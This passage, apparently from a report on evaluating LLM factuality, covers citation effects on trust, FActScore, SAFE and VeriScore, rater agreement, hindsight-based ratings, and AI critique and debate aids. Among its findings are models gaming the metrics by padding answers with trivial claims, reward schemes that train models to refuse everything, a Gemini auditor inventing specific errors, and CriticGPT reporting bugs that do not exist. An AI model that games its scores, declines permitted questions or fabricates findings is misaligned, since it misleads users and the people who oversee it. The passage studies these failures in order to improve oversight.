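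Trust rose with nearly every display, even though the answer still contained the same errors. This could be reasonable, since a system that marks its errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't. But everyone saw the unmarked version first, so some of the change may come from the order.

Do and colleagues did not measure whether people caught more errors. Their scores also came from people or from a comparison with a corrected answer, neither of which is available in a live system. If a detector coloured an invented date green, a rater might not check it. Before using such a display, a project should test raters on answers where the colours are sometimes wrong and compare d′ with and without the colours.

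### Citations that people don't open

A citation can increase trust without anyone reading the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants got citations to relevant pages, and others got random ones from earlier participants' questions.

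People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and "checking" meant hovering over a number to see the web address. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73).

The size of the effect is less certain than the analysis suggests, because it treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten of them. The relevant pages also weren't the chatbot's sources, since the software found them by searching for the answer after the chatbot had written it. The experiment therefore tests how citation marks affect trust, not whether people recognise grounded answers. The result is consistent with the votes in Search Arena, where irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting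 ones.

Liu and colleagues studied four search chatbots in early 2023. Annotators rated how useful each answer was, then opened and checked its citations, which took about four minutes per answer.

| System | Citations that supported their sentence | Sentences with full support | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
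| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Raters found the system with the least accurate citations the most useful and the one with the most accurate citations the least useful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96, but the averages in the table give the same figure, so it rests on only four data points. The usefulness ratings also differ by less than 0.3. The pattern may arise because Bing Chat copied more text from its sources. When asked what drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution that its citations supported but that didn't answer the question. The table therefore doesn't show that people like inaccurate citations. But usefulness ratings given before checking the citations are almost no guide to whether those citations support the answer, since YouChat was rated most useful even though its citations fully supported only one sentence in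 nine.

Researchers can check whether raters read the evidence by logging how often they open it. Researchers can also plant correct answers paired with irrelevant passages, as the GopherCite team did. Raters who approve these are relying on the presence of a citation or on what they already know.

### Genuine quotations that mislead

A quotation can be exact and still give the wrong impression. Suppose a longer history of the library reads: "A mill owner gave the first £100. Public subscription paid for the rest." A model could quote only the first sentence to support the claim that a mill owner paid. The program would find the quotation, and a rater who saw nothing else might accept it. The WebGPT and GopherCite teams both warned about selective quotation and suggested debate, in which another model looks for evidence on the other side.

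The source can also be wrong, or not meant literally. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative when raters compared them with the benchmark's reference answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, but a high support score doesn't guarantee that the answers are true.

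Requiring quotations can favour false answers. It is hard to find a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something can more easily support the false answer. The true claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher would need evidence about every president. A rating task should let an answer include several passages and an explanation of how they fit together, or it will penalise sound inferences.

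### The reading room with two passages

The passage may also be about the wrong subject. In the study by Kwok and colleagues, GPT-4o was worse at judging medical answers when given a wrong passage than when given none. A person who follows every instruction can make the same mistake. Suppose a rater judges the four answers about the town library twice. The first time, the passage is the real source: "The reading room opened in spring 1911. Public subscription paid for it." The second time, it comes from a history of another town's library: "The reading room opened in autumn 1908. A mill owner paid for it."

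| Answer | With the right passage | With the wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| A: spring 1911, public subscription | Both claims supported | Both contradicted |
| B: early twentieth century, community support | Both supported | Date supported, community support not |
| C: 14 April 1911, £2,400 from a mill owner | Year supported, day and sum unsupported, donor contradicted | Donor supported, year and day contradicted, sum unsupported |
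| D: "I don't know" | No claim to check | No claim to check |

A rater who has the right passage rejects C's inventions, but A and B are equally well supported. To rank A above B, the rater must also judge how fully each answer responds to the user. D ranks last among the honest answers on that criterion.

If raters are given the wrong passage, B does best because its vague date fits both libraries. C comes next with one supported claim out of four, and A has none. The preference data would record wins for B and C over A, the only answer that was both specific and grounded. Adding raters wouldn't help, since careful people reading the same passage would reach the same verdicts. A word-overlap filter like the one Kwok and colleagues used wouldn't help either, because both passages are about the opening of a reading room.

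The page title would probably reveal the mistake, so raters should see the title and say whether the passage is about the right library before they judge any claims. They may need practice at this. In the AIS study, annotators accepted a passage about a charity founded by "mayer" as evidence about the musician John Mayer, while the stricter researchers thought the passage didn't establish which Mayer it meant. If a rater can't establish which library the passage describes, the right verdict on A, B and C is "cannot tell", and the project should find a better passage or leave the comparison out of the training data.

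## Rating claims instead of whole answers

Even when raters have the right source, a project still has to turn their verdicts on separate claims into a score for the whole answer. Forer found that people's overall ratings misled more than their ratings of single statements, which is a reason to start with the claims. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. A person or a model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "It opened in 1911" becomes "The reading room opened in 1911."
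2. They drop anything that no source could settle, such as advice, opinions and jokes.
3. A rater labels each remaining claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted.
4. Another rater, who hasn't seen the labels, judges how useful the answer would be to the user.
5. The project combines the labels and the usefulness rating by a rule it fixed in advance.

Hosking and colleagues found that people see more factual errors in an answer that doesn't fit the request, so it is worth having different people rate support and usefulness. To combine their ratings, a project can reject answers with too little support and rank the rest by usefulness, or it can add up points for both.

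### Points for the four library answers

A strict scoring rule could give 1 point to a supported claim that is as precise as the question requires, 0 to a vague claim or an admission of ignorance, −1 to an unsupported claim and −2 to a contradicted one. The table compares this rule with a lenient one, under which unsupported claims lose no points and vague claims earn 1.

| Answer | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
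|---|---|---|
| A: spring 1911, public subscription | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B: early twentieth century, community support | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| C: 14 April 1911, £2,400 from a mill owner | 1 − 1 − 1 − 2 = −3 | 1 + 0 + 0 − 2 = −1 |
| D: "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Under the strict rule, A scores highest and C scores lower than an admission of ignorance. Under the lenient rule, B ties with A, so a model would lose no points for being vague. It would also lose none for inventing details. If C kept its day and its £2,400 but credited the money to public subscription, it would score 2 under the lenient rule, the same as A, and 0 under the strict rule.

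The strict rule also has a weakness, because the total grows with length. An answer with ten supported claims and five fabricated ones scores 5 and beats A. A project can prevent this by capping the credit at the number of things the user asked for, which is two here, and leaving the penalties uncapped. The long answer then scores −3.

If raters check claims against the web instead of the model's own source, a guess that happens to be right gains 1 point and a refuted one loses 2, so guessing raises the model's expected score whenever it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

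### FActScore and SAFE

The best-known score of this kind comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, and had freelancers check them against Wikipedia. The score for one answer is:

f(y) = supported claims in y / all claims in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answered. The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but not for many other subjects.

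InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. The freelancers could also label a claim irrelevant, which counted as a failure in the published scores. Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the person, so leaving out irrelevant claims would raise its score to about 85%. That increase is about as large as the gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity.

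Each answer contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost $4 to check. At that price, checking both answers once in each of HelpSteer3-Preference's 40,476 comparisons would cost about $324,000. To reduce the cost of checking, Min and colleagues built an automatic version, which came within two percentage points of the human score when they chose the best checking method for each system. Its verdicts on single claims were less reliable than its average score, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. The average is accurate enough for ranking models, but a reward for a particular answer depends on the verdicts on that answer's claims.

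In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks claims using web search instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each to make sense alone and drops the irrelevant ones. It then runs several searches for each remaining claim and decides whether the results support it. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, and it cost about a twentieth as much as the raters. If the sample is typical, SAFE was about 15 percentage points more accurate than they were. The sample doesn't include facts on which SAFE and the raters agreed, and both could have been wrong about those.

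The researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" here might mean only better than an underpaid crowd worker. The raters may also have had worse evidence. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) note in *VERISCORE* that SAFE's evaluation used only FActScore's biographies, so the human labels seem to come from Min and colleagues' freelancers, who had to rely on Wikipedia while SAFE searched the whole web.

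Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed that handicap in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had three people with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies and used the majority verdict as the standard. They also tested their own method, BAFE, which checks claims against Wikipedia first and runs a single web search only for those that fail.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
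|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (automatic) | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it looked at only one Wikipedia page. For example, a film's director may appear on the film's page but not on the page of one of its actors. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and search snippets sometimes lacked the context needed to judge a claim.

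### Correcting for short answers

Precision, the share of claims that pass, favours short answers. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims passed, compared with 90.5% at 500 words. The model seemed to run out of facts it could state reliably. Early mistakes contributed little to later ones.

SAFE's designers added a measure of how much an answer tells the user. Let S be the number of supported claims, T the number of all claims and K the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Then:

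P = S / T

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a very low value of either pulls the score down. *HalluLens* (2025) gives the example of Claude 3 Haiku, which had the highest precision of the models tested on SAFE's benchmark (92.8%) but an F1@64 of only 73.5, because its answers contained too few facts.

The correction brings back an incentive to guess. As long as an answer has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if that claim's chance of passing is more than half the current score. Suppose K is 10 and the model has evidence for six facts about the library.

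| Answer | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 100% | 0.18 |
| All six facts | 100% | 0.75 |
| The six facts and four guesses, two of them right | 80% | 0.80 |

Guessed claims raise the score on average even when each has only a 50% chance of passing. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise further, so another claim helps only if it is more likely to pass than the average claim already there.

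The score therefore depends on K, which has no natural value. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Song and colleagues set K at the median number of claims in all the models' answers, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes it as the median number of supported claims, which is lower. With either definition, adding a wordier model to the comparison can change the other models' scores.

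### What came after SAFE

Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against a source, and it uses the neighbouring sentences to keep each claim in context. The earlier method SAFE had extracted claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". Three people compared the two methods' lists of claims for texts from eight sources and preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements.

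VeriScore has become a common starting point. *Only Say What You Know* runs it with GPT-5, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes another fast method, FaStFact, which saves searches by first checking how confident a model is about each claim. This shortcut could be risky for fabricated details that sound plausible, since the model may be confident about those too.

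Searching the web rarely disproves an invented claim. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted only 2.8% and were inconclusive for the rest. In a project that relies on search, the penalty for unsupported claims will therefore matter far more than the penalty for contradicted ones, and some of the claims penalised as unsupported will be true.

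*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. When they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Replacing web search with the subject's Wikipedia article lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the models. A project should therefore read "unsupported" as "not found in this evidence" and call a claim fabricated only after checking what information the model had.

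### Padding with safe claims

A model can raise its precision by adding claims that are almost certain to be true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, trained models to do this. Mistral-7B's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54%. After the model was trained to write obvious statements, such as that a footballer belongs to a football squad, it scored 83%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82%.

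Their remedy is to keep only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. They measure how informative a claim is by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only obvious facts:

informativeness = −log P(claim | obvious facts)

For a biography, the obvious facts might be that the subject is a person and is famous. A claim with a 95% chance of being true given those facts scores about 0.05, and one with a 5% chance scores about 3. With this filter, results for the padded biographies fell to 36% for Mistral-7B and below 1% for GPT-2, while results for ordinary ones fell only from 54% to 50%.

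Human raters can ask whether each claim would be equally true of other cases, and give it no credit if it would. They should ask this only about supported claims, because an invented detail can also seem unique to the case. No one has tested how this question affects ratings of model answers.

Other padding is informative but off the subject. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with five published methods for improving accuracy. One was the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. In practice its relevance part counted for little, and answers with more true but irrelevant claims earned more. Such claims appeared in about two-fifths of the long answers from every method that wrote at length, and also from the untrained model. (The researchers used far less training than some of the original papers, so the results don't show that the methods fail at full scale.)

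Irrelevant claims are hard to filter out. Song and colleagues criticised SAFE's relevance check for deleting claims worth checking, and Zhao and colleagues left the check out of BAFE. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of a model that judged relevance, 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. A human rater could review the removed claims, which are usually a minority.

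### Where one claim ends

Precision also depends on how finely a rater splits the answer. If Answer C is split into four claims and only the year is correct, its precision is 25%. If the rater treats "14 April 1911" as one claim and "a gift of £2,400 from a mill owner" as another, its precision is zero. SAFE once split a single description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, so one fact could be counted several times.

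Some statements lose their meaning when split into smaller claims. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Someone could confirm the event, the precedent and the misconduct separately without showing that one led to another. *TriQua* (2026) tests whether a newer method can keep claims small while preserving their qualifications.

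Automatic splitting is also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. But many differences in splitting are harmless. *VetScore* (2026) checked 120 splits of veterinary answers and found problems in 11, and correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006. A project team can test whether the differences matter for its own data by having two people split the same 50 answers and comparing the final scores.

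Raters disagree about whether claims are supported, as well as about how to split an answer into claims. Min and colleagues' freelancers agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system, but two graduate students who labelled 200 FActScore claims for *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) agreed on only 73%. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), people agreed only a little more than chance would predict on which scientific claims were worth checking (a kappa of 0.29) and on whether the evidence supported them (0.30).

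Experts also disagree, often about how strictly to read a claim. *NewsBench* (2026) reports agreement of 0.39, where 1 is perfect. It gives the example of a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a legitimacy problem. Reasonable people can differ on how many states a source must quote to support that claim.

Raters seem to agree more when they have clearer instructions and a fixed passage. Two experts who judged health claims for *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) agreed on 64% in the first round and 72% after discussing their disagreements and refining the guidelines. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two new annotators received the passage behind each original verdict, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of 50 claims. Annotators in that study also rated each claim's importance separately, which would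 let a project penalise a wrong donor more than a wrong street number.

### True claims in a misleading order

Raters can label every claim correctly and still miss that the story is false. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the same events in a different order. In one example, a man is violent towards his partner, and she later leaves him and goes out with someone else. If the retelling puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence, although each event did happen.

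FActScore did no better than chance at separating the 1,303 accurate summaries from the reordered ones (an AUC of 0.50). The best result, an AUC of only 0.64, came from using GPT-4o mini to judge each text as a whole. Zheng and colleagues improved on the claim-based methods by also checking the order of events, but that check wouldn't catch other misleading combinations, such as a true account of a donor that leaves out the public subscription.

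The same models did better with whole texts than with separate claims, so a project should still have raters consider the whole answer. After labelling the claims, a rater can write down what a reader would conclude from the answer and check that conclusion against the source as one more claim.

### Truth before preference

A project can also have raters judge whether the claims are true before they choose an answer. When Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues asked about truth after each choice, people still usually preferred falsehoods.

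The best support for this comes from research on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after seeing it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* covers 182 studies and finds that repetition raises truth ratings by about 0.37 standard deviations. In an experiment by Brashier and colleagues (*An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*), some people first rated how interesting statements were, while others rated how true they were. Repetition made statements more believable only for those who had rated interest. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* suggests that people who judge a statement's truth when they first read it may store a "true" or "false" tag and recall it later.

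A preference question is like the interest rating because raters can answer either without considering truth. Asking about truth first might therefore stop an invented donor from becoming more believable each time he appears in another answer. But these experiments tested repeated statements, not choices between answers. Asking about truth also can't give raters knowledge they lack, and Hosking and colleagues' raters missed factual errors even when looking for them.

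### Credit for doubt

A rating task that treats all hedges alike teaches a model either to sound certain, if hedges are punished, or to be evasive, if they are rewarded. To avoid both, *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) instructs a judging model to mark separately whether an answer contains a major error, invented specifics or calibrated uncertainty, meaning doubt that matches the evidence. Such doubt counts slightly in an answer's favour, but only if it shows appropriate caution rather than evasion.

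Human raters could apply the same distinction to the library's opening date. They should give full credit to "The source gives spring 1911 but no exact day", because the user learns what the evidence does and doesn't establish, and no credit to "It may have opened on 14 April", because the day is still a guess.

Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance can teach it to decline every question. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error. Subtracting a point from each gives 1, 0 and −2, the strict rule's values for a supported claim, an admission of ignorance and a contradicted claim. As under that rule, answering earns more than declining on average only if the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right. A small model facing hard questions seldom is, so it can earn the most by always declining.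 In the reproduction, every run that used the released learning rate or skipped an initial stage of supervised training ended in refusals.

Some scores hide this behaviour. After training with another method, FLAME, the model declined 85% of 1,000 short factual questions, up from 81%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but its number of correct answers fell from 34 to 32. After training with a third method, FAITH, the model wrote biographies with an average of 0.6 claims. When only relevant claims were counted, its precision rose from 28% to 37%, the highest of any model, but its F1@K fell from 0.33 to 0.04.

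Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the abstention rate with every score. A project that trains on ratings can also penalise "I don't know" when the model had a source with the answer, and score it zero when the model had none.

### Waiting for the consequences

Some claims become easy to judge once the user has acted on them. A customer who buys a television because a chatbot said it had an 8K screen will soon find out whether it does. Liang and colleagues used this in RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). After each conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed. The evaluator picks the better conversation only after seeing these outcomes. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't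 improve it by raising false hopes.

A model again replaced the human raters during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the two resulting chatbots with 200 participants, who each shopped with help from one of them. One chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the customer saw the outcome. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met their requirement, then rated their satisfaction again and chose whether to keep the purchase.

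| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so an immediate rating would have missed nearly all of the difference between them. Delayed ratings also helped outside shopping, raising the score from 0.44 to 0.50 on the general hallucination test where immediate ratings had left it almost unchanged.

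The participants chose from set questions, received answers written in advance and learned the outcome within minutes. In medicine or law, the consequences may take years and have many causes. A wrong opening date for a library may never have consequences, because a user who repeats "14 April 1911" to a friend is unlikely to hear that it was wrong. A project can create a consequence by having raters choose an answer, showing them the source and letting them choose again. It would train on the second choice and compare the two to measure how often raters preferred an answer only because they couldn't check it.

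## AI help for raters

Checking claims one by one is slow, so a project may have a second model do part of the work. SAFE replaces the rater, but the forms of help described here leave the decision to a person. This help is useful only if that person can check what the second model writes, because that text can also be persuasive without being true.

Suppose a rater has answer C about the town library (14 April 1911, £2,400, a mill owner) but not the source. A second model could help in four ways:

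| Form of help | What the rater might see | What the rater can check |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a verdict | "Accurate. Local records confirm that a mill owner paid." | Only whether the explanation contradicts itself |
| Retrieved evidence | "Public subscription paid for it," with the page title | Whether the passage supports each claim |
| Critique | "The source gives no exact day and no sum." | Each listed error, if the rater can open the source |
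| Debate | One model defends the mill owner and another the subscription | Whatever the models quote, and whether each answers the other |

### Easier to check than to solve

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's recommendation. Its main example is a maze. If a model's answer is only that a path through exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the model also draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds and needs to solve the maze only when the path crosses a wall.

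Suppose that solving a maze takes five minutes, following a drawn path takes 20 seconds, and the model's path is right 60% of the time. The person then needs 20 seconds plus 40% of five minutes, or 2 minutes 20 seconds on average. In general, checking first saves time when:

v < a × t

Here v is the time a check takes, t is the time the person needs to solve the problem alone, and a is the share of the model's solutions that pass the check. The person and the model together can do better than either alone, even if the model is worse at mazes than the person. But while the check can confirm a solution, it can't show that none exists, since one blocked path doesn't rule out others.

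Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the model's answer in five, and in all five the person and model together beat either one alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the model's answer and confidence score had the same effect without any explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and both groups include written reasons, so later experiments are a fairer test.

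### Explanations against search results

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people, in five groups of 16, judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and made them hard to check on purpose. One group read ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search system. Another read a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs. A third read ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim.

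ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the published group averages, counting every judgement that differed from ChatGPT's verdict as a flag.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
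| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with the explanation (74%) and the paragraphs (73%), but they took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 with the paragraphs. But copying ChatGPT's verdict every time would have given 78% accuracy. When the verdict was wrong, people with the explanation did worse than people with no help. The groups are too small to rank the d′ values closely, but the higher c shows that a verdict made people much more reluctant to disagree.

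If the rates in the table held for other models, raters would be more accurate overall with an explanation than with the paragraphs once the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Many current models would probably be right that often on claims like these. However, people accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts, so training on such judgements rewards errors backed by the helper's explanations.

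When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a reader could find the mistake without knowing anything about Hughes.

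Reading arguments for both sides made people defer less but gave them little help in deciding whether a claim was true. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins as a baseball manager, ChatGPT supported the claim by repeating that he was third and opposed it by saying he was fifth. A reader who didn't follow baseball couldn't tell which of these equally confident statements to believe.

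### Evidence with and without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a larger study at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a model to check sentences from Gemini's replies to users. The model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups of raters different parts of this output.

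The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the checking model had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. There were ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and one group had no help.

| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better than unaided (79.3% against 71.3%) | No significant change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
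| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Much better (86%) | Worse than unaided |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse than unaided |
| Verdict alone | Better | No significant change |
| Two full checks with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters relied too much on the model when its verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score, which made it more convincing. Of the nine forms of help, only quoted evidence significantly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Support for this gain is modest. Its p-value was 0.023, and if none of the nine forms worked, at least one would still produce a result that strong by luck about one time in five.

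The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. Seeing evidence no longer made raters more accurate, and seeing the full output, with a verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the model saved them less work.

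### Critics that find errors and invent them

A critique can direct a rater to possible errors in an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, which quotes lines from an answer and comments on what is wrong with them. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes. They then rated critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one error that a good critique should mention.

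CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Raters also preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on errors ChatGPT had made itself, rather than inserted ones.

But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and critiques with more comments contained more of both kinds. The researchers controlled this by generating several critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of:

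r + λ × n

Here r is a reward model's score for the critique and n is the number of passages it comments on. A higher λ selects longer critiques, which contain more real bugs and more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant training a separate chatbot for each.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. They often deleted its comments. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of contractors working alone. The contractors could run the code to check whether a reported bug was real.

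CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate set not selected that way. Some second raters may also have believed a false criticism.

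A critic helps a model judge only under similar conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. The judges could see the whole problem, and a critic said whether it agreed with the answer. Compared with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed, adding the critic raised macro F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairs. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Removing the later rounds of argument changed little, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

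A checking model can also invent all of its findings. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

| Documents | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Two, checked one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
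| Ten, in batches of seven and three | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48, in six batches of eight | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last group, Gemini's error report listed phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which appeared in none of the papers. It made these fabrications sound specific by giving page numbers, supposed original wording and reasons for each.

Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to scale, but a batch of eight is hardly larger than the batch of seven in which Gemini found 15 of 21 errors. They gave Gemini web addresses instead of the text, and acknowledge that it may have failed to open the documents. The study tested one model with one run per condition, so it gives little evidence of how often other checkers fail this way. They are still right that a program should search the document for every phrase a checker reports. That search would have rejected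 the squirrel phrase, although it can't show whether a phrase that does occur is an error.

### How a debate works

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Debate is meant to make a false argument harder to defend, because an equally capable opponent can attack it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not.

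At the start of each round, both debaters receive the question, their assigned answer and the transcript so far. They write up to 150 words each at the same time, so neither can respond to the other until the next round. A program compares any text a debater presents as a quotation with the story, marking exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. After three rounds, the judge picks an answer.

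An opponent can also expose a genuine but misleading quotation. If one model quoted only the sentence about the mill owner's first £100, the other would have a reason to quote the next sentence, about the public subscription.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser, who defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. The advice and the debate each totalled 900 words.

| Help | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
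|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the story score about 89% or better on such questions, so debate brought human judges close to the best accuracy they could expect. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy. When judges chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the debater defending the right one had picked weak quotations.

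The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Model judges became more accurate when two persuasive models debated, but less accurate when a single persuasive model advised them. Training a helper to win raters' approval is therefore riskier if nobody argues against the helper.

Khan and colleagues limit their result to debates with verified evidence. Without the quotation check, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. The 21 human judges were also selected and trained, and many rating projects might not have the budget for that.

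### Debates without a hidden story

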